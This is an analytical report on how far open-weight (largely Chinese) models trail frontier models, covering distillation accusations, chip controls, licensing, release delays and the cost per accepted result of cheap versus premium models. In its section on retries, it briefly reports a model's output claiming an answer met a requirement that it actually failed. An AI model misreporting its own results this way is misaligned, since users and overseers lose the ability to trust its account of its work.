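Better algorithms and data reduce the compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many to train o1. R1 came out four months after o1-preview. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in the later stages of training. One pair of models also isn't enough to show how fast the compute requirement falls.

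Simple arithmetic shows how much falling compute needs could explain. A company's effective compute is its compute adjusted for improvements in method. If the leader has *k* times as much as the follower, and both grow by a factor of *g* each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after log *k* ÷ log *g* years. For illustration, suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. A company with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would be a year behind, and one with a third would be just under six months behind. For a company with a tenth to be only four months behind, effective compute would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

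The formula also shows why the lag can hold steady while both sides spend far more each year, since it depends on the ratio between their spending. Epoch AI weakly guesses that this ratio has not changed much. But unless progress is extraordinarily fast, a lag of three to six months implies an effective handicap well below tenfold. This is partly because companies differ less in the compute behind their best models than in their total budgets. Smaller budgets may also make the poorer developers more efficient. They try risky designs that save compute, while a leader whose training runs are many times larger loses many times more if such a design fails.

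### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Most people now use the word more loosely, for any training on a stronger model's outputs. Lambert prefers the term synthetic data in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

The method can be quite simple. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former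 Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use from one expensive query, since the Chinese team can train on the American model's solution to a hard problem as often as it likes.

DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller Qwen models, and the results show the strengths and limits of this method. Epoch AI compared the models' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

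| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of its teacher's ability on MATH with about a twenty-fifth of the active parameters, but it scored less than half as high as R1 on GPQA. A distilled model can therefore look closer to its teacher on a narrow test than it is in general, which may be one reason open-weight models trail by longer on private tests than on public ones.

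There is less evidence about distillation across wider sets of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model from the American research institute Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large models they learned from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. Epoch AI guesses from such cases that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. By the arithmetic above, narrowing the gap from tenfold to threefold would halve a one-year lag.

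### The dispute over distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation early in 2026. In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published the fullest official accusation in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms. They describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring this data.

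Release dates limit how much some models on the agencies' lists could have contributed to training the open models. The agencies link GPT-5 to the training of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it can only have helped with later versions. They also write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released only about five weeks before Moonshot launched K3. That was long enough to use Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but probably too short for them to shape pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Older American models on the lists could have contributed more.

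The agencies infer the importance of distillation mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is weak evidence in either direction. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models, so billions of tokens can make a real difference, but the number of tokens doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would be without them.

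Chinese officials rejected the American account. At talks in Chengdu in July, they called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitment, a US official told Reuters. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that, after the advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The same US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' operations told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a critic of China who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, also made a smaller claim than Washington's, calling the theft part of the reason for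 China's rapid progress, according to Just Security, a law and policy forum.

Lambert's position has shifted somewhat. In February he thought that constant distillation probably explained a large part of the catching up, though less as developers came to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. By mid-2026 he expected that changes in access to American models would not determine the balance between open and closed models. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further, calling distillation "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress, though it grants that answers from frontier models give a new reasoning model a very efficient start.

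All of these parties have interests at stake. Lambert has spent years building and promoting open models, Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and the US government wants to preserve an American lead. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that some researchers doubt the recent accusations on grounds of timing and technical effectiveness, while others have found evidence for them.

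Nobody has measured how good a leading Chinese model would be if its developer had never used outputs from American models, which is the question that matters most to this dispute. A company would have to train the same large model twice, with and without those outputs, and publish the comparison. Epoch AI's "several times" is a weak guess from much smaller cases. A successful block on distillation would provide a partial test. Michael Kratsios, who wrote a White House memo on the subject in April, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). After a block, the gap should widen if he is right and change little if Lambert is right.

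Even if developers could no longer distil closed models, they could still learn from open-weight ones. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, and may be easier to distil because developers can modify them. American companies already use them this way. Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the same use of GPT or Claude. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese models. But distilling an open-weight model cannot transfer abilities that only closed models have.

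### What could widen the gap

Closed developers have one growing advantage. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks like those customers bring, and people who work in Claude Code or Codex all day supply Anthropic and OpenAI with many such tasks. When a company runs Kimi K3 on its own servers, Moonshot learns nothing from its use. Interconnects calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers can dominate. American developers can also buy specialised training data from an established industry of expert contractors, which Lambert found lacking in China. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects one to appear there because the business is easy to enter.

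In the Huxiu interview, published in July, Lambert predicted that the recognised gap between American and Chinese models would widen to six to nine months, or even a year, over the following twelve months. Five months later, that had not yet happened. The best Chinese open-weight model was still only about three months behind on Raschka's measure.

Differences in compute could also widen the capability gap. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips. Frontier companies can also use more copies of better models to help with their own research. Epoch AI judged in April that this help was at most noticeable, but expected it to grow within a few years, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stayed fixed. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said the gap between the United States and China may be widening.

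Chinese developers can't simply buy more chips to end the shortage. On 16 November, Washington announced further restrictions on their access to advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Most of the teams Lambert visited trained on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's only to run finished models, because Huawei's could not support large-scale training. Meituan has trained a large model on Chinese chips alone, which suggests that this limit is loosening, at least for some companies. Smuggled chips and rented foreign computers ease the shortage somewhat, and the restrictions push Huawei to improve. Lambert expects Huawei to need several years to match Nvidia in training. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years and is less sure about later years.

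A US restriction on Chinese models would keep American customers from using them without making the models any worse. The best American open-weight model is about six months behind the frontier and the best Chinese one about three, so a complete ban would roughly double the lag for those customers at once. It could also slow American open-weight developers, who could no longer train their models on the outputs of Chinese ones.

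By May 2026, congressional bills, an executive order and committee oversight were targeting American companies that build on Chinese models. In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert blames these measures on the term "distillation attacks", which he says confuses a technique every developer uses with the abuse of other companies' services. In July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Lambert's Interconnects and many other companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that opposes "premature restrictions" on open models and defends distillation. Anthropic is not among the signatories.

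Lambert thinks a lasting ban is impossible in practice. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of customers, so another country could train and publish what the United States had banned. A ban would plausibly fail to stop individual programmers, who could download a model from anywhere. But large banks and hosting providers would be much more likely to obey the law, and such customers matter most to frontier providers' revenue.

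### What could end open releases

A developer could keep pace with the frontier and still stop publishing its weights. How far open-weight models lag therefore depends partly on business decisions, and several developers have already become less open.

Moonshot has quickly tightened its licences. Under the licence for Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name prominently in its product. By July the K3 licence required most companies that resell access to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson sees a general trend towards stricter terms and fears it would leave frontier companies freer to raise prices. He acknowledges that DeepSeek has made its licence more permissive.

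Some developers offer their strongest models only through an interface. Alibaba has done this since mid-2024 while publishing most of its other models, and it now releases more of those on its own service first. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in July 2024 calling open-source AI "the path forward", but the company launched Muse Spark in 2026 without releasing the weights. Epoch AI reported in April that Meta planned to eventually offer open versions of its new generation of models.

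The cost of training explains much of this. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but someone has to pay for the chips and electricity that train a model. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, asks where that money will come from. He says that if the accusations of distillation are true, open-weight developers are benefiting from training that closed companies paid for. He suspects Chinese industrial policy covers part of the cost but says outsiders can't tell how much.

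Publishing weights wins Chinese developers attention and customers while they are catching up, according to Huxiu. A company that has found its customers, or has caught up, has less reason to keep publishing them. Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble as early as late 2026, and the effect on their models to appear three to nine months later. If he is right, models released in autumn 2026 would not show the effect yet.

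The releases have continued so far. Moonshot published K3 and K3.1 Pro in the second half of 2026. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has followed Inkling with Inkling 2 Small. Lambert (2026) discusses Inkling 2 Small alongside Amazon's Ergo in *Podcast #21*.

The evidence that Meta has returned to open weights is weaker. *Open Language Models*, an October lecture (Lambert, 2026), lists Muse beside Llama among the open-weight families, which suggests that Meta has published some Muse weights. But Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models has no Meta release between Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and August 2026.

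Companies that earn their money elsewhere have the steadiest reasons to publish their models. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron models because it expects customisable AI to increase demand for its chips, Axios reports, and Lambert considers it the best American hope of regaining the lead in open models. Amazon can earn money by hosting Ergo on its cloud. Moonshot and Z.ai, the open-weight developers closest to the frontier, depend much more on what people pay for the models themselves. If they stopped releasing weights, customers who need open models could end up as far behind the frontier as the American open models are, even if Chinese research continued at full speed.

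### When frontier providers hold back

Frontier providers can also change the gap by delaying their own models. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. He wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused model launches. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, and that it may extend the delay if progress by January is too slow.

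A paused launch, unlike a delayed training run, can hide a provider's lead. Suppose a provider finishes a model in January but keeps it for its own staff until July, while an open-weight developer matches the provider's best public model in February. If no rival releases anything better, customers would see no gap from February to July. The provider would still be months ahead, and its own researchers could use the stronger model. Estimates based on public release dates would miss this lead.

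Outsiders also cannot distil a model that has not been released. Epoch AI lists this among the limits on how much distillation can help a follower catch up. Interconnected expects restricted releases to cause only a temporary setback, mostly for independent Chinese laboratories, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own. Holding a model back could therefore shrink the gap that customers see at first but widen it later, because followers would have had less to learn from.

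A delay in training postpones the capability itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks is a little under half of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed in early December. But the gap is measured from the best closed model, whichever company makes it. If OpenAI or Google releases a stronger model on schedule, Anthropic would lose part of its position and the open-weight lag would not change. Customers will not see the effect until the postponed model would have gone on sale.

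Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes an industry-wide rule that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. The rule would weaken one of the advantages that could widen the capability gap, because frontier companies would wait longer to use their best models for research. Chinese developers would gain ground unless they accepted the same limit, so Amodei pairs his plan with international coordination on safety and continued controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, identifies the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as three that Amodei supports for restraining China.

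## Price per token and cost per accepted result

The price per token is a poor guide to whether an open-weight model that has caught up with a frontier model will save a buyer money. Models need different numbers of tokens for the same task, and a buyer who gets a wrong answer has to notice the mistake and pay for another attempt.

### The same task in different numbers of tokens

Artificial Analysis ran every model at its maximum reasoning setting to get its July figures of $0.95 per task for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* also gives costs per task of $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.47 for GLM-5.2.

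K3's cost per task was only 9% lower than Sol's, although its list prices were 40% to 50% lower. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists Sol's prices that month as $5 and $30. Weighted by price, K3 must therefore have used 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as Sol.

*The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026), a paper on systems that mix strong and cheap models, recommends splitting a cost difference into a price factor and a volume factor. A model with a higher price per token can use fewer tokens. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September at 2.5 times Sol's price per token, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that it cost only about 60% more per task, so it needed roughly a third fewer tokens than Sol.

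*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task. In 21.8% of the pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total, in one case 28 times more. An older comparison, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. The July figures for K3 and Sol fall within that range.

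Closed models can also waste tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software bugs. Kimi K2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5. The gap remained on the bugs that every model fixed, so it did not come from some models attempting harder work. The models that used the most tokens tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly. Buyers would struggle to predict token use, since human ratings of a bug's difficulty were only a weak guide to it and the models underestimated their own consumption.

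Many models let the buyer set how much they reason before they answer, and this effort setting also affects the cost of a result. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varied it for eight models on four benchmarks. On coding tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, raising the effort from low to extra high increased the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, made 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

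Cost per task also depends heavily on the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on 1 September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Eight days later it cost $7.63 because the firm had moved to a harder version of its suite, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* later listed $10.85. Anthropic's prices for the model had not changed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports $17.79 per task for Opus 5 and $22.30 for Fable 5 on long office projects. These figures are useful for comparing models on the same version of a test, but a company can't use them to set a budget. The July figures are still useful because Artificial Analysis ran open-weight and closed models on the same tasks.

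### What cached input does to the bill

An agent re-reads its history at every step, and that history keeps growing. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) recorded the traffic of a coding agent and found that cached input made up 94.75% of all tokens and output 0.36%. In sessions of at least 20 turns, the agent re-read an average of 70,000 cached tokens per turn in the first tenth of the session and 372,000 in the last tenth.

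The table shows the cost of one turn with 100,000 cached tokens, 2,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic lowered the price of cached input from $1 per million tokens on Fable 5 to $0.25 on Fable 5.1 and kept the other prices the same. The table omits the extra 25% that Anthropic charges for storing new text in the cache.

| Part of the turn | Tokens | Cost, cached at $1 | Cost, cached at $0.25 |
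|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 100,000 | $0.100 | $0.025 |
| New input, at $10 | 2,000 | $0.020 | $0.020 |
| Output, at $50 | 1,000 | $0.050 | $0.050 |
| Total | 103,000 | $0.170 | $0.095 |

A 75% cut in the price of cached tokens lowers the cost of the turn by 44%, because cached tokens make up only 59% of the original bill. They are 97% of all tokens, but each output token costs 50 times as much as a cached one.

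Woolf overlooks this distinction. He writes that cached text makes up 96% to 99% of token spending in agent coding, and concludes that Anthropic's cut made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use. That conclusion is plausible only if the percentages are shares of the money spent. With the same new input and output as in the example, the saving would be 38% with a history of 70,000 tokens and 63% with one of 372,000. It would reach 70% at about 980,000 tokens, close to the model's one-million-token limit.

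Artificial Analysis measured an even smaller saving. The lower cached price cut the cost per task by about $1.40, or 27%, from what would otherwise have been $5.16. Artificial Analysis's suite includes short questions that leave a model little to re-read. Even with the saving, Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 because it wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens.

In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach (2026) kept Anthropic's Claude Code harness but sent its requests to Kimi K3. Over 115 requests, the model processed 13.64 million input tokens, 12.95 million of them cached, and wrote 82,307 output tokens. The session cost $7.18. Dubach estimated that the same traffic would have cost $23.92 at Fable 5's prices. Cached text made up 94% of the tokens and about 54% of the bill. He cautions that Claude might have used a different number of tokens.

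At Fable 5.2's December prices, the same traffic would cost about $11.40, and K3's cost advantage would shrink from 70% to 37%. Most of the fall comes from cached text. Lowering the cached price from $1 to $0.20 would alone have cut the bill to about $13.60. The rest comes from Anthropic's lower prices for new input and output. Moonshot has also lowered its prices with K3.1 Pro, which costs a third less than K3 for new input and output.

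Trimming the history is a less reliable way to save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the text returned by an agent's tools raised the bill by 6.8%. The agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and rereading it.

### Cost per accepted result

Some cheap models stay far cheaper however the buyer counts tokens. On business strategy and operations tasks, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports $3.48 per task for Fable 5 and $0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 12 points lower. Whether those points are worth a hundredfold difference in cost depends on what a failure costs the buyer. The cost per accepted result is a way to count this. It covers everything the buyer spends, including retries and checking, to get one output that the buyer can use:

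cost per accepted result = (model cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) ÷ success rate

Dividing by the success rate accounts for retries. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the buyer always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability 1 − *p*, a third with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. These probabilities add up to an average of 1/*p* attempts, which is 1.67 at a success rate of 60% and 1.18 at 85%.

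The model cost has to be an average over all attempts, because failures usually cost more than successes. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K2 used about two million more tokens on the bugs that no model fixed than on those that every model fixed, while for GPT-5 the difference was less than half a million. The models seemed unable to detect when they could not solve a task and stop.

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.47 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, and a premium model costs $2.75 and succeeds 85% of the time. The costs are the July figures for GLM-5.2 and Fable 5, and the success rates are invented.

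| Cost of checking one attempt | Cheap model, per accepted result | Premium model, per accepted result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.78 | $3.24 |
| $1 | $2.45 | $4.41 |
| $5 | $9.12 | $9.12 |
| $20 | $34.12 | $26.76 |

If checking is free, the cheap model costs about a quarter as much per accepted result as the premium one. Their costs are equal at $5 per check, and above that the premium model is cheaper. Five dollars buys about nine minutes of work at the average US hourly wage, which Sun and colleagues put at $33.54. Even making the cheap model free would raise this break-even point only to $6.60, or about twelve minutes, because each failure also wastes a check.

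The break-even point is very sensitive to the gap in success rates. On a test of automated workflows in business software, Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 a score of 62% and GPT-6 Astra 69%. If those were the two success rates and the costs stayed at $0.47 and $2.75, the premium model would be worth buying only if each check cost nearly $20 or more, which is about 35 minutes of someone's time. A buyer therefore needs success rates measured on its own tasks. A combined index score is no substitute, because a score of 57 doesn't mean the model succeeds 57% of the time.

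Cheap models therefore suit work whose results cost little to check. A programmer with good automatic tests can find out in seconds whether a change works, and a bookkeeper can see whether the figures a model has copied from an invoice add up to the printed total. A lawyer who has to verify every sentence of a contract summary may spend more on that check than the summary would cost from any model. Automating the checks makes cheap models more attractive even if the models and their prices stay the same.

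Waiting for a model can cost more than either running it or checking its work. Sun and colleagues valued the user's waiting time at the average wage. On terminal tasks, it made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting they compared for GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-sized OpenAI model. Fable 5.1 wrote about 78,000 output tokens per task in the September tests. At its usual speed of 62 tokens a second, that takes 21 minutes, which would add $11.70 in wages to a $7.63 bill. Astra needed about 27,000 tokens for the same score. These waiting costs are upper limits, because people usually do something else while an agent runs.

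### When a retry fails like the first attempt

The formula assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. Some failures are random, and a retry has a fair chance of fixing them. Sun and colleagues often saw a model fail at high effort on a task it had solved at low effort, but when they compared four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as random variation would produce.

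Many other failures come from the task itself. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, all eight models fixed 230 of the 500 bugs, so none failed on more than 54%. Even if each had failed on 54%, independently of the others, all eight would have failed together on only about four bugs. They failed together on 100, so some bugs were too hard for any of them. Two attempts by the same model are likely to have even more in common than attempts by different models.

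Uneven task difficulty raises the cheap model's cost more than the premium model's. Suppose the cheap model's 60% success rate is an average of 90% on the easier half of the tasks and 30% on the harder half. It then needs 2.22 attempts per accepted result instead of 1.67, and with $5 checks its cost rises from $9.12 to $12.16. If the premium model succeeds on 95% of the easier half and 75% of the harder half, its cost rises only to $9.25. If the cheap model can't do some of the tasks at all, retrying them will never produce an accepted result. A sensible buyer stops after a failure or two and gives the task to a stronger model or a person, as in a cascade.

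Checks also sometimes accept wrong answers. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact law for retry costs in that case. In the example, suppose the $5 check accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. The cheap model's cost per accepted result falls to $8.55 and the premium model's to $8.96, so the cheap model now looks like the better buy. But about 6% of its accepted results are wrong, compared with under 2% for the premium model. A careless check makes the weaker model look like better value because the cost per accepted result leaves out what the buyer will later pay for these errors.

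Asking the model to check its own work does not solve this. In one terminal task that Sun and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol's output at its highest effort stated that the answer met a numerical requirement, but the answer failed an outside test that the low-effort run passed.

### The same weights from different hosts

The success rate of an open-weight model also depends on who runs it. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, using data from the last quarter of 2025 from AI Ping, a Chinese service that gives customers access to many hosting providers. They combined samples of its request logs with the list prices and technical limits of 29 providers, continuous speed measurements, and tests of how providers handled requests in the common formats.

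For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price, but they differed much more in other ways. The share of requests that got a slow response ranged from under 0.3% at some hosts to nearly 5% at others. Some hosts accepted much shorter texts than others for the same model, which rules them out for work such as reviewing a large body of code. Of the 18 hosts tested on request formats, an average of about 12 per model accepted OpenAI's format, but fewer than four accepted Anthropic's. A company whose software uses Anthropic's format therefore has far fewer hosts to choose from.

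When a request failed, some providers returned an empty answer with the code that normally means success. A program that relies on the code will accept the empty answer, so the customer has to write extra checks for each host. The cost per accepted result should include the cost of those checks.

About 1.5 million requests to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B cost 4,577 yuan when AI Ping chose the host for each one, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan at the official price. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among hosts raised the average output speed by about 90%. But Li and colleagues did not test whether the answers were equally good. They note that a host may compress a model or change its settings without changing the model's name, so part of the saving could come from a worse version. Several of them work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits from the conclusion that customers should choose among hosts.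 They have not published the threshold they used to call a response slow. Outsiders can check the differences in request formats and error messages more easily than the gains in price and speed.

### Running the model in-house

A company that runs the model on its own machines avoids the differences between hosts but has to do the hosts' work itself. Hardware is the largest cost for the biggest models. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would need at least six chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, not counting memory for the text being processed. Compressing the weights reduces the hardware needed but can change the quality of the answers, so the company has to measure the success rate again.

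The machines and the staff who maintain them cost the same whether they are busy or idle, so the cost per task depends on volume. At a hypothetical $50,000 a month, a company would need about 7,000 sessions like Dubach's a month to match the $7.18 he paid for one. Below that, buying access from a host is cheaper. Companies with constant, heavy use have the strongest financial case for running their own models, though others may still do so to control their data.

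Data rules often decide where a company may run a model. They can specify the country where the data must stay and how long a supplier may keep it. Under such rules, it matters whether a prompt goes to Moonshot's own service, a host in the customer's country or a machine in the customer's building, even though the weights are the same. Dubach points out that running a model locally does not by itself make it secure or compliant. The company becomes responsible for access, storage and recovery from failures.

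Chinese models usually need additional review, at least in American companies. Lawyers have to read the licence, which for K3 restricts companies that resell access, and consider the distillation accusations and the bills in Congress aimed at companies that build on Chinese models. Security staff have to test a model whose training data they cannot inspect. If the review costs $20,000, another invented figure, a company would need nearly 8,800 tasks to recover the money at the July difference of $2.28 per task between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5, assuming equal success rates. Moonshot replaced K3 with a stronger model after about three months, and a company that wants the best open-weight model each time has to at least repeat the security tests and measure success rates again.

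## Ways to combine cheap and premium models

The model with the lowest cost per accepted result varies from task to task, so a buyer with mixed work has reason to use more than one. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) credits FrugalGPT (2023) with introducing the cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and a stronger one takes over if the answer looks poor. RouteLLM (2024) uses a router, trained on records of which answers people preferred, to pick one of two models before either answers. Both systems handled single questions, but much of the later research deals with agents. An agent may call a model hundreds of times on one task, so two models can share the work.

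### Six patterns

The simplest way to combine models is to assign one to each type of task, such as copying figures from invoices or reviewing contracts. A company tests several models on a sample of each type and chooses one. Its software then sends every new request to the model chosen for that type, without assessing how hard the individual request is.

For each request, a router estimates how likely each available model is to answer well and typically picks the cheapest one that clears a threshold. Only the chosen model runs, so the buyer never pays for a failed first attempt, but there is no second model to correct a bad choice.

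In a cascade, the cheap model attempts the whole task and a check decides whether to accept the result. If the result fails, the premium model does the task, usually from the beginning. The check can be a software test, another model, a time limit, or a confidence score based on the probabilities the cheap model gave its words. A cascade can also use a single model. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) describes a cascade that gives a model four tries at a programming problem and, if those fail the tests, four more with extended reasoning turned on.

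With a premium planner and cheap workers, the premium model directs the task from start to finish. It divides the task into parts and writes a short brief for each. Cheap models carry out the briefs in separate sessions and return reports, which the premium model combines into the result.

A cheap model can instead run the session and send a premium model a short question when it gets stuck. The premium model doesn't read the rest of the session, so each exchange costs little. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a 5,000-token question and a 1,000-token reply cost $0.08. This works only if the cheap model can tell when it is stuck, but the models Bai and colleagues tested seemed unable to.

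A cheap model can write the draft for every task and a premium model can review it. This saves most when the output is long and the input short, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. Suppose a document runs to 10,000 tokens and the reviewer writes 1,000 tokens of corrections. Excluding reasoning tokens, writing the document with Fable 5.2 would cost $0.40. A draft from Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $0.10 and Fable's review $0.12, a saving of 45%. If both models must also read 50,000 tokens of source documents, the cost is $0.80 with Fable alone and $0.72 with both, a saving of 10%.

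### One coding task, two patterns

In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) had a stronger lead model work with a cheap worker model on a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. The task was to add module-loading options to the interpreter for the ABS programming language. The lead was GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The worker was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single workstation graphics card.

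In a cascade, Qwen would try the whole task first. It would have to find the code that loads modules, change it and pass the tests. Sol would start only if Qwen failed, working from the original code at its usual cost. Qwen would probably fail, since it solved only 5 of the 30 DeepSWE tasks that Gu and Lin had it try alone. Sol alone costs $2.11 per task on average. If a Qwen attempt costs $0.30 (an invented figure) and the tests are free, the cascade averages $0.30 + 25/30 × $2.11 = $2.06 per task, a saving of about 2%.

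In Gu and Lin's harness, Sol started by sending Qwen a brief of just over 40 words. Sol asked Qwen to inspect the module loader, its cache and the tests without editing anything, and to report back in at most 150 words with file names and line numbers. Qwen did the searching in its own session, so the user paid for Sol to read only the report. Under the harness's standing instructions, Sol then checks any fact its fix depends on, writes the code itself, and has Qwen run the tests and report only the failures.

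Across 50 DeepSWE tasks, Sol solved 29 alone and 29 with Qwen as a worker. Qwen's help cut Sol's cost from $2.11 to $0.70 per task, and Qwen would have added about $0.10 at a hosting provider's prices, for a total saving of 62%. The small model could save this much because it never had to solve a whole task. With Qwen, the median task took 38 minutes instead of 25.

### When a cascade pays for itself

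Let *c* be the cost of the cheap attempt, *k* the cost of checking it, *P* the cost of the premium model, and *a* the share of cheap results that the check accepts. Every task costs *c* + *k*, and the rejected share also costs *P*:

cascade cost = *c* + *k* + (1 − *a*) × *P*

This is less than *P*, the cost of always using the premium model, when *c* + *k* < *a* × *P*. The table uses July costs per task for the cheap model, GLM-5.2 ($0.47), and two premium models. The $0.10 for an automatic check is invented.

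| Premium model | Cost per task | Accepted share needed | Cascade cost if 60% pass | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.75 | 21% | $1.67 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.04 | 55% | $0.99 | 5% |

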